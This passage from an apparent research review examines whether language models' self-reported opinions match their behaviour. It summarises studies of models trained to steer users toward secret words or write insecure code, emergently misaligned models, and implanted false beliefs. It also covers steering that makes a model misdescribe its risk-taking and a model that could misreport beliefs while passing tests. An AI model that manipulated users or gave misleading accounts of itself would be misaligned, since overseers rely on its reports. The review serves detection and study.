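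Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether the character could have beliefs. They describe the opposing view of the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks characters exist only in the user's mind. Birch argues that no single continuing mind corresponds to the character, because several models may contribute to one conversation.

Congdon considers the search for a physical location fruitless, and an opinion researcher can probably ignore the hardware. But it matters whether the researcher attributes an opinion to the weights, the conversation or the character, because that determines which answers should agree.

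| Holder | Suitable measure | Which answers should agree |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Ratings and classified answers from many new conversations, with varied wordings and no persona | Answers from different conversations |
| One conversation | Ratings in separate branches from the same point, and text from that conversation | Answers within the conversation, but not across conversations |
| The character | Ratings and classified text produced in the role | Answers in the role, but not answers without it |

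Suppose a researcher has ten conversations with a model about public finances. At the end of each, the researcher asks about a wealth tax ten times in separate branches. In five conversations every answer is +2, and in the other five every answer is −2. The weights then have no settled opinion, but the model holds a firm one within each conversation. If every conversation had instead produced five answers of +2 and five of −2, the overall average and spread would be identical, but the model would hold no firm opinion in any conversation. Researchers therefore need to report separately how much answers vary within conversations and between them.

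Ward and colleagues make a similar distinction for traits such as truthfulness. They call a trait *stationary* if it stays the same during an interaction and *reflective* if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in that interaction. They found that truthfulness could be either, depending on the context. If an opinion is reflective, it is better attributed to the conversation than to the model's weights.

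In most simulated debates, the opinion to measure is the character's, but only while the agent stays in its role. When the agent leaves its role, as in the 2023 paragraph that affirmed both sides of the climate question, a classifier's score may not reflect the opinion of either the character or the model.

### When there is no settled opinion

A rating scale returns a number whether or not the model has an opinion. All three accounts of belief allow that it may have none. Its answers may be inconsistent, or there may be no single position that predicts its behaviour, or no internal state that meets the criteria. In the last case, Herrmann and Levinstein think attributing beliefs to the model would be much less useful.

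A wealth tax is a likely example. The question leaves out the rate, who would pay and what the government would do with the money. A model's answers might consistently include the points that some assets are hard to value and that great fortunes give their owners political power, while the model has no stable way of weighing these points against each other. The wording of the prompt could then determine which point gets more weight. Asking about a specific tax would remove some of the ambiguity but wouldn't necessarily produce a stable opinion.

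Having no settled opinion is different from being neutral, even though both can produce an average rating of 0. A model may also have learned to decline questions about a tax but still favour the tax when it recommends a budget. Researchers would miss that opinion if they only asked the model about the tax directly.

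## Tests in which the experimenter knows the opinion in advance

When a model's self-reported rating disagrees with the classification of its text, researchers usually can't tell which one is wrong. If they gave the model the opinion themselves, they can check both measurements against it.

### Opinions assigned in a prompt

The simplest way to give a model an opinion is to write it into the persona, but the result then depends on how closely the model follows the persona as well as on how accurate the measure is. When the classifier's rating differs from the assigned opinion, people can read the text to tell whether the classifier misread it or the model didn't follow its persona.

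Self-reported ratings can be right too easily, since an agent may simply copy the opinion from its persona.

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built a simulation in which the correct answer is an exact number that changes during the debate. Twenty agents discuss whether the fictional town of Aldenvale should expand its railway or keep its roads. The researchers invented the town so that models would have no strong opinion of their own. Software outside the language model stores each agent's belief b, from 0 (roads) to 1 (rail). Before an agent speaks, the software converts b into one of nine phrases, such as "completely committed to rail expansion", and the model writes a comment of one or two sentences. A classifier then rates the comment's support for rail as a number e between 0 and 1, and every listener's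 belief changes:

b′ = b + η(e − b) + ρ(b₀ − b)

Here b₀ is the listener's initial belief, η is how far the listener moves towards what it hears, and ρ is how strongly its initial belief pulls it back. Both η and ρ depend on the listener's stubbornness, κ. A stubborn listener has a small η and a large ρ.

In every round, each agent also rated its own opinion from 0 to 100, and these ratings did not affect the simulation. The researchers could therefore compare both measures with the stored belief. They also ran groups of very persuadable agents, which should have reached a consensus near their initial average of 0.50.

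| Model | Correlation of classified comments with stored belief | Correlation of self-ratings with stored belief | Consensus of persuadable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The self-ratings did slightly better than the comments for all four models, but rating was an easier task. The belief is stored outside the model, so an agent knows it only from its prompt, and to rate it the agent presumably just turned the phrase there into a number. To comment, it had to convey the same information in a sentence or two of ordinary speech.

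The last column shows how little a high correlation guarantees. With Llama 4 Scout, the classified comments correlated at 0.94 with the stored beliefs, but they came out as too favourable to roads across the whole scale. The persuadable agents believed what they heard, so the error grew until nearly all support for rail had disappeared. The update rule explains why. If all agents share the same belief and stubbornness, and every comment comes across as δ too low, the group settles below its starting point by

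δ / (κ(1 − γ))

where γ is the rate at which agents retain old evidence, set to 0.7. With a δ of 0.05, stubborn agents (κ = 16) end up only 0.01 too low. For persuadable agents (κ = 0.1) the formula gives 1.67, which is more than the whole scale, so they drift all the way to the end of it. The study doesn't separate errors in writing the comments from errors in reading them.

Akbar and colleagues also tried to estimate each agent's stubbornness, κ, from how far it moved after each comment. They ranked the seven levels correctly for all four models, but their estimates were too low, by a larger proportion for persuadable agents. They estimated a κ of 32 as 25 to 30, and a κ of 1 as 0.3 to 0.5.

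### Behaviour trained into the weights

Researchers can prevent copying by training the disposition into the model. They train it on examples of a behaviour without describing the behaviour in words, then ask the model about itself in a new conversation. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, for example, and found that the models could then report this tendency.

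In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. One model learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, and all of its answers about itself matched that training. A second learned to write insecure code, and 82% of its answers matched its training. The third learned to steer users into saying a secret word, and its answers matched its training in 72% of cases for one word and 68% for another.

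The questions included 0–100 ratings, one-word choices and, for the secret word, requests for a dictionary definition or a situation in which it might come up. Some of these scores therefore included free-text answers. But the paper pools the question types, so it doesn't show which format worked best. It also doesn't report how often the models actually gambled or wrote insecure code.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model examined itself. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself a risk-taker. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the correct answers. This would make sense if the same push towards "risk" affected both the model's choices and its words.

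Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test, with quantities instead of broad tendencies. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character gave random weights, from −100 to +100, to five features such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher score:

score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here ω is a weight and o is the option's value on that feature. The researchers showed the models 50 choices per character but never the weights. Common sense could not reveal the weights, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they were using, and asked the models to report those weights in separate conversations.

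The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for versions without the training. The true correlations for the trained models are probably somewhat higher, because estimates based on 50 choices contain errors. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

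### Good behaviour, bad reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of different sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, so they tended to report the reverse of what they did.

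In a separate training run of the largest model, accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices. At an early checkpoint, its choices matched the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The gap between choices and reports may depend on where the model stores the preferences. A 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers reported its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

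*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) found a similar failure. After training on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, Llama 3.1 8B left out all five for 90% of dishes, up from 4%. But when Agarwal asked it which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

The model's answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, so Agarwal concludes that its only trouble is listing its constraints on request. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the model avoided garlic in just 19% of dishes in that test, while a model that leaves out all five ingredients 90% of the time would avoid garlic in at least 90%. The two results may come from different versions of the model.

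In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) measured both free text and self-reports. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in other areas. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. The original GPT-4.1 scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts for harmfulness. The models also rated themselves and chose between words such as "good" and "evil" to describe themselves. Both scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

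| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79, although part of this comes from the easy contrast between the original models and the harmful ones. After retraining on correct answers, the trivia models described themselves as nearly harmless, but their replies still scored 0.43. The models may have understated their own harmfulness, but the gap could also come from the scoring, which counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. A model that was harmful one time in ten could therefore still get a high score. The researchers also knew what each model was trained on but not how harmful that training should have made it, so this experiment tests the direction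 of a change better than its size.

### Implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used classified free text instead of self-ratings. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their most successful method trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They compared this with putting the fact in a prompt and with editing specific parts of the model.

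The researchers then gave the model tasks in which the belief would show, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer better fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. By this measure, the prompt and the documents usually worked, except for absurd facts, while editing mostly failed. Truth probes trained on the model's activations also classified most false facts as true after either the prompt or the documents, except for the absurd ones.

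The researchers challenged the belief by warning the model that its recent training contained something false, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only in their prompt often gave it up, while those trained on the documents mostly defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods by training a model on documents consistent with whatever facts its prompt contained. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up the beliefs in longer arguments. An opinion assigned by a persona may be similarly fragile, so a simulation that measures it after one calm post could overestimate how firmly the agent holds it.

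Even training doesn't always produce a consistent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and it used this law to solve physics problems. But when they asked it to find the mistake in a text about the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A perfect classifier would give these two answers opposite labels. The experimenter knows what the training contained, but not how fully the model accepted it. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only factual beliefs, not judgements about what is right or desirable.

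### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model can describe itself correctly without special knowledge of itself. For example, it may predict that it would side with climate scientists simply because AI assistants usually do. *Privileged access* means having information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. An opinion classifier is an outside observer, so if models have no privileged access to their opinions, a good classifier with enough of a model's text could in principle measure those opinions as accurately as the model's own rating does.

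Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would reply with an even number. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does on new tasks, it may be using information that the examples don't contain.

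| What the models predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B is swayed by hints or doubts | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The results for short answers support privileged access, but those for hints and doubts don't. When the models predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, they also did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally before describing it, which might work for a single word but not for a whole review. If so, a model may have no privileged access to the stance of its own posts.

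*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another explanation for the positive results, which is that models generally predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models tried to judge whether they had written a text at a high or low temperature. They did no better than chance or than another model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

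The outsider can even be a simple classifier instead of a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The model had to predict which of three categories described how strongly its internal states favoured one answer over the other. On one version of this task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

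Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their behaviour at 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35, though averaging also removes some noise. In a more direct comparison, a model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

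These results don't contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues, because a model can't work out how much Macbeth cares about ceilings from general knowledge of AI assistants. Models can sometimes report specific preferences that they have learned from examples, but when asked about their ordinary tendencies, they seem to describe a typical AI assistant.

### The missing comparison

Akbar and colleagues compared both self-ratings and classified text with a known opinion, but the prompt supplied that opinion. Plunkett and colleagues studied dispositions trained into the weights but scored only self-reports. Slocum and colleagues also studied trained dispositions, and they classified the models' text and probed their activations but collected no self-ratings. Vaugrante and colleagues used both measures but had no exact value to compare them with. None of these studies trained a model to hold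 an opinion of known strength and then compared both measures with it.

Researchers could adapt the method of Plunkett and colleagues for such a test. They would invent a policy question and train copies of a model on budget decisions that imply positions from −2 to +2 but never state them. They would check what each copy had learned by having it make new decisions. Each copy would then rate its opinion, explain it in free text and write a post about the policy for readers. A classifier and several people would rate both texts without knowing the copy's position.

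Comparing the rating with the explanation would show the effect of the answer format, and comparing the explanation with the post would show the effect of the occasion. The researchers should report average errors as well as correlations, and include negated versions of the policy. The smaller Qwen3 models would be especially interesting to test, because they might give reversed ratings. If they did but wrote posts that matched their decisions, the classifier would have a clear advantage. If the posts were reversed too, even a perfect classifier would get the models' opinions wrong.

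## Whether self-reports predict what models decide and do

Researchers who don't know a model's opinion in advance can still check whether a measure of it predicts what the model later does. The results so far seem to conflict. The probabilities strong models state predict their decisions well, but models' descriptions of their own personality and values predict their behaviour poorly.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

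In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder turned the interpretationist account of belief into a statistical test. They asked nine models many questions about the same case and checked whether a single hidden number, the latent belief, could account for all the answers.

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and try to eliminate the rest, it read part of a transcript and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the social science domain, it read the materials of an experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result. Every question had a right answer that the model couldn't see.

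For each case, the model gave 16 outputs. The examples here are for kidney disease.

| Kind of output | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Likelihood chosen from a list | 2 | "Somewhat likely", or a range of percentages |
| Plain decision | 1 | Screen this patient or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
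| Decision with error costs | 4 | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient is sick, lose 1 point if not |

The last three examples describe the same decision in different words. To maximize average points, somebody should take a bet that gains r points or loses 1 whenever the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4. Smolin and Wilder also used r = 2, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

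They write z for the latent belief, a number between 0 and 1. For each kind of decision j, the formula is:

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers. The slope β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and a larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. Together, α and β determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". If β is 2 and α is 2.77, for example, that belief is 20%. The model would then screen a patient about 88% of the time at a belief of 40%, and about 16% of the time at a belief of 10%.

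For the stated probability, the formula is:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

Under this formula, the model's stated probabilities scatter around z, and a higher φ keeps them closer to it. With z = 0.3 and φ = 20, they average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The formula also puts z on the probability scale. Without it, z would still rank the cases, but a z of 0.3 wouldn't mean 30%.

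Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on most of the cases. In the remaining cases, they estimated the hidden number z from some of a model's outputs and predicted the others, for example all 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers. They measured success mainly with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on types of decision and whole domains left out of the fitting.

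A researcher might not need all 16 outputs. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other outputs. For example, if the inferred belief had a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability would have a concordance of at least 0.86. For weak models, the percentage was considerably lower.

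Weak models also applied their beliefs inconsistently, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. Their stated probabilities could still show which patients they considered more likely to be ill, but not the exact probability at which they would act. These differences were mostly absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

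This is the best evidence so far that a self-report can predict what a model decides, but the decisions were unusually similar to the self-report task. Twelve of the 13 came with a threshold, a cost ratio or a payoff, so a model could answer by estimating the probability again and applying the rule. Only the plain decision let the model choose how much certainty to require. Some of the predictive success also comes from differences between the cases. If one patient is old and diabetic and another is young and healthy, most models will rate the first as more likely to be ill and screen that patient first, so another model's probabilities might have predicted many of the same decisions.

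### How much depends on the conversation

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning before it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

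Another test measured how well answers from one conversation predict answers in another. Evidence from a different piece of reasoning about the same case was useful, but predictions usually improved, sometimes substantially, when the evidence came from the same piece of reasoning as the decisions. The model's weights and the case therefore account for part of the belief, and the conversation adds to it, so a rating from a new conversation misses whatever the original one added.

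Preferences can also change several times within a single piece of reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents chose to move left, right, up or down. The action they favoured changed six times on average before they settled on one. Even when an agent was more than 90% likely to choose the action it eventually took, its favoured action had a 9% chance of changing at least once afterwards. A rating taken halfway through an agent's reasoning about a policy could be just as provisional, although these agents were choosing simple moves rather than forming opinions.

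### Information that the stated probability leaves out

A model's stated probability can predict its decisions well and still omit information the model uses to make them. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them with it. If patients it diagnoses turn out to have heart disease more often than undiagnosed patients given the same probability, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probabilities don't.

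Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used this to test whether a stated probability p could be the belief behind a model's decisions. Wilder is a co-author of that study too. The first condition is that the decision a tells an observer nothing more about the true state θ once p is known:

a ⊥ θ | p

The other condition is that decisions change in a consistent direction as p rises, for example towards diagnosing the disease. Yamin and colleagues proved that these two conditions are all that an outsider can test without assuming anything about the model's goals. If both hold, the decisions look exactly like those of a roughly rational agent who believes p.

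One study tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, one with minimal reasoning and one with extensive reasoning. The models estimated probabilities and made diagnoses in separate conversations, for 200 cases from each of four medical datasets. For each diagnosis, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the first condition in a statistical test, so the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama, but only 5% to 6% for the other models. In half of the 16 combinations, the 95% interval for the improvement included zero or lay below it.

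The models did better on the second condition. In nine combinations, the decisions clearly moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Another six were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama on the fever dataset violated it.

The models' probabilities weren't always consistent with each other. A patient's overall chance of illness should equal the weighted average of the chances under each possible value of an unknown detail, such as another symptom. All the models typically deviated from this rule more than a simple statistical baseline did, and models whose probabilities fit their decisions well didn't necessarily deviate less. So a model's self-reports can be useful predictors even if they don't obey the laws of probability. Passing both main tests also doesn't prove that a model is honest, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport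 its beliefs and still pass.

### Questionnaires about personality and values

A personality rating is much vaguer than an estimate of the probability that one patient is ill. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two personality questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-control. The models then completed behavioural tasks. In the risk-taking task, they chose how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. In the sycophancy task, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured social stereotyping and honesty about their own confidence.

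Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction known from research on people, and chance would give 50%. Three large models matched that research most often, Qwen3-235B (82%), GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%), but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

The 52% figure is compatible with self-reports predicting some behaviour. Chance alone would make only about 5% of the associations significant at the usual threshold, so some self-reports were related to behaviour, though often not in the way they are in people. If models that rated themselves as agreeable consistently resisted pressure from users more than other models did, a questionnaire could still predict their behaviour, although the label "agreeable" would be misleading.

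In a second experiment, Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable. The models' questionnaire scores changed so much that the instruction could be reliably detected from them, but their sycophancy barely changed. In an opinion simulation, a persona could likewise control how an agent describes itself but not how it responds to others.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions to the behaviour more closely. They reworded statements from psychological questionnaires to describe how a model gives advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement about what the model recommends to people who are upset. They then created 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice and has two options, one in line with the statement and one against it. The models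 replied in their own words, and Gemini 3 Flash classified each reply by the option it recommended. Its labels were right for all 100 replies the researchers checked.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale doesn't have to correspond to choosing the impulsive option half the time. The researchers also used only situations in which people disagreed about what to do, where even a cautious adviser might often recommend the bolder option. Comparing the models with each other is a better test, and those that rated themselves as more impulsive often didn't give more impulsive advice.

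Contreras found a similar gap for wordiness. Across 25 models, self-ratings correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in the models' answers. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.47, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

The general principles a model endorses can also fail to predict its choices in specific situations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models to endorse or reject 23 principles, with ten paraphrases of each question, and then had them choose between two options in concrete situations. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it. For example, a model that endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the situations has a difference of 0.4. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

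Some of these differences reveal a double standard. GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on how much people contribute. When told that a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others demanded an equal bonus, it attributed the demand to self-interest. But when the prompt said "you" instead of "your colleague", it attributed the same demand to the difficulty of measuring performance.

Other differences aren't real contradictions. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one person to save five, but wouldn't steer a car into two people to save five. Many people would make the same distinction. Another question asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and the model then had to choose a partner in the role of Peter or Kate. A view about people in general doesn't determine which partner one person should choose. The average of about 0.36 therefore mixes inconsistency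 with reasonable responses to new details.

### Specific questions, shared conversations and personas

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether these poor results came from how researchers had asked. They varied three things, in all eight combinations, with 11 models and four tasks similar to those in *The Personality Illusion*.

The questions were either broad, taken from a Big Five questionnaire, or specific, based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. A broad question might be whether the model is cautious, and a specific one might be whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviour above about 0.20, while specific intentions reach correlations of about 0.47.

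The researchers gave each model the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. To create variation within each model, they either changed settings such as the temperature and system prompt or gave it 30 different personas.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 with risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The specific questions had much higher correlations, which the table shows.

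| Task | Same conversation, varied settings | Separate conversations, varied settings | Separate conversations, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| Social stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The sycophancy result shows why measuring self-reports and behaviour in the same conversation can be misleading. The questionnaire asked the models to evaluate a particular way of behaving, and they tended to adopt it afterwards without being told to, so the self-report helped to produce the behaviour it seemed to predict. Under the same settings, the models' sycophancy with the questionnaire in view was unrelated to their sycophancy without it (a correlation of −0.02). Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each prompt in a fresh conversation.

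For honesty, most of the relationship remained after the separation. For stereotyping, the self-reports predicted behaviour quite well, but in reverse. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try too hard to suppress a bias. Their average correlation of 0.40 for the specific questions excludes the stereotyping task, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. The explanation is speculative for language models, but the pattern is stable enough that anyone who took the self-reports at face value would pick a model that stereotypes more.

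The correlation between self-reports and behaviour also varied widely between models. For Qwen3-235B, it was 0.72 when both were measured in the same conversation and −0.14 when they were measured in separate ones. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations. Personas made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations, but didn't restore the correlation with behaviour for any model that had lost it.

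The experiment explains much of the conflict with the studies of probability. Han and colleagues asked broad questions and used separate conversations, the combination least likely to work. Smolin and Wilder asked about exactly what the model had to decide. Their prompts for probabilities and decisions also contained the same patient profile, so the model could use the same evidence for both answers even in separate conversations.

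The researchers also tried to predict different things, a difference the experiment didn't test. Smolin and Wilder tried to predict which of many cases a model would treat differently, and the cases really did differ. In the experiments with varied settings, the researchers tried to predict how one model's behaviour changes with its temperature or system prompt, and those changes may be mostly noise. If a model's real tendency hardly varies between conditions, its self-reports could be perfectly accurate and still show a correlation of zero. The studies that compare different models avoid this problem, but they have only a couple of dozen data points, and the models may use the rating scale differently.

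### Different internal directions for words and actions

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked inside four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the cause of the gap between self-reports and behavior. They used *steering*, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's activations as it runs. If a single internal disposition towards risk governs both a model's self-reports and its behavior, steering along the right direction should change both.

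The researchers built directions from several sources and tested them on two risk-taking games and two questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it was much larger than the effects of random directions.

| Source of the direction | Effects on behaviour | Effects on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or of broad personality profiles | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
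| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Most of the effect on behaviour in the last row, the apparent exception, came from cues about quantity. An instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" teaches the model to choose larger numbers, which looks like risk-taking in these games. After the researchers removed such cues from the directions, only 32% of the effect remained.

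The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports, so pushing a model along one hardly moved it along the other. The researchers could therefore combine them freely. When both pointed the same way, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. When one was reversed, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a steered model could describe itself as more cautious while taking bigger risks.

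Self-reports and behaviour may still have something in common inside a model. The effects shrank much more when the researchers deleted the relevant directions from all of the model's later processing instead of just from the steering, perhaps because self-reports and behaviour both depend on steps such as producing a number. Even behaviour alone didn't seem to reflect a general disposition towards risk, since directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

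The study covers only risk-taking, in small models that had not been trained to take risks. Models trained on risky choices can often report the tendency afterwards, so training may create a link between self-reports and behavior that is otherwise weak or missing. For opinions, the equivalent finding would be a direction that changes how a model rates a wealth tax but not its budget recommendations.

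### From probabilities to contested opinions

The good results for probabilities don't automatically apply to opinions. Whether a patient has kidney disease is a fact, and a model that estimates its probability well in one prompt will tend to do so in another, which keeps the two answers close to each other. This may partly explain why more capable models are more consistent. There is no such fact to keep a model's answers consistent on whether a country should tax wealth. Its rating could depend on the tone of the question and its budget advice on the user's goals, without either answer being a factual error.

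Ratings of support have a less clear link to decisions than probabilities do. A bet that gains 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%, but no similar threshold determines how strongly a model has to favour a wealth tax before it should recommend one. Somebody can rate the tax +1 and still leave it out of a budget because another tax is easier to collect. Researchers can only expect stronger support to make a recommendation more likely, other things being equal.

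Only one of the two tests by Yamin and colleagues works for opinions. It checks whether recommendations become more common as ratings rise. The other tests for missing information, which requires a true outcome to predict, and "should" questions have no true outcome that everybody accepts.

The latent-belief model would need fewer changes, because Smolin and Wilder fitted it only to the models' answers and didn't use the correct ones. A researcher could replace the 500 patients with 500 versions of a wealth tax that differ in rate, exemptions and use of the money, and replace the medical decisions with budget recommendations. The hidden number would then represent support instead of probability. A support of 0.6 doesn't mean anything by itself, unlike a probability of 0.6, but the fit could still show whether a single level of support for each version accounts for a language model's answers.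 The researcher would need many versions because a single rating of "a wealth tax" from one model can't be correlated with anything.

The factual predictions behind an opinion are probably more like the medical cases. A model's forecast of how much revenue a tax will raise might predict its advice well when the user cares only about revenue, but poorly when the dispute is about fairness.

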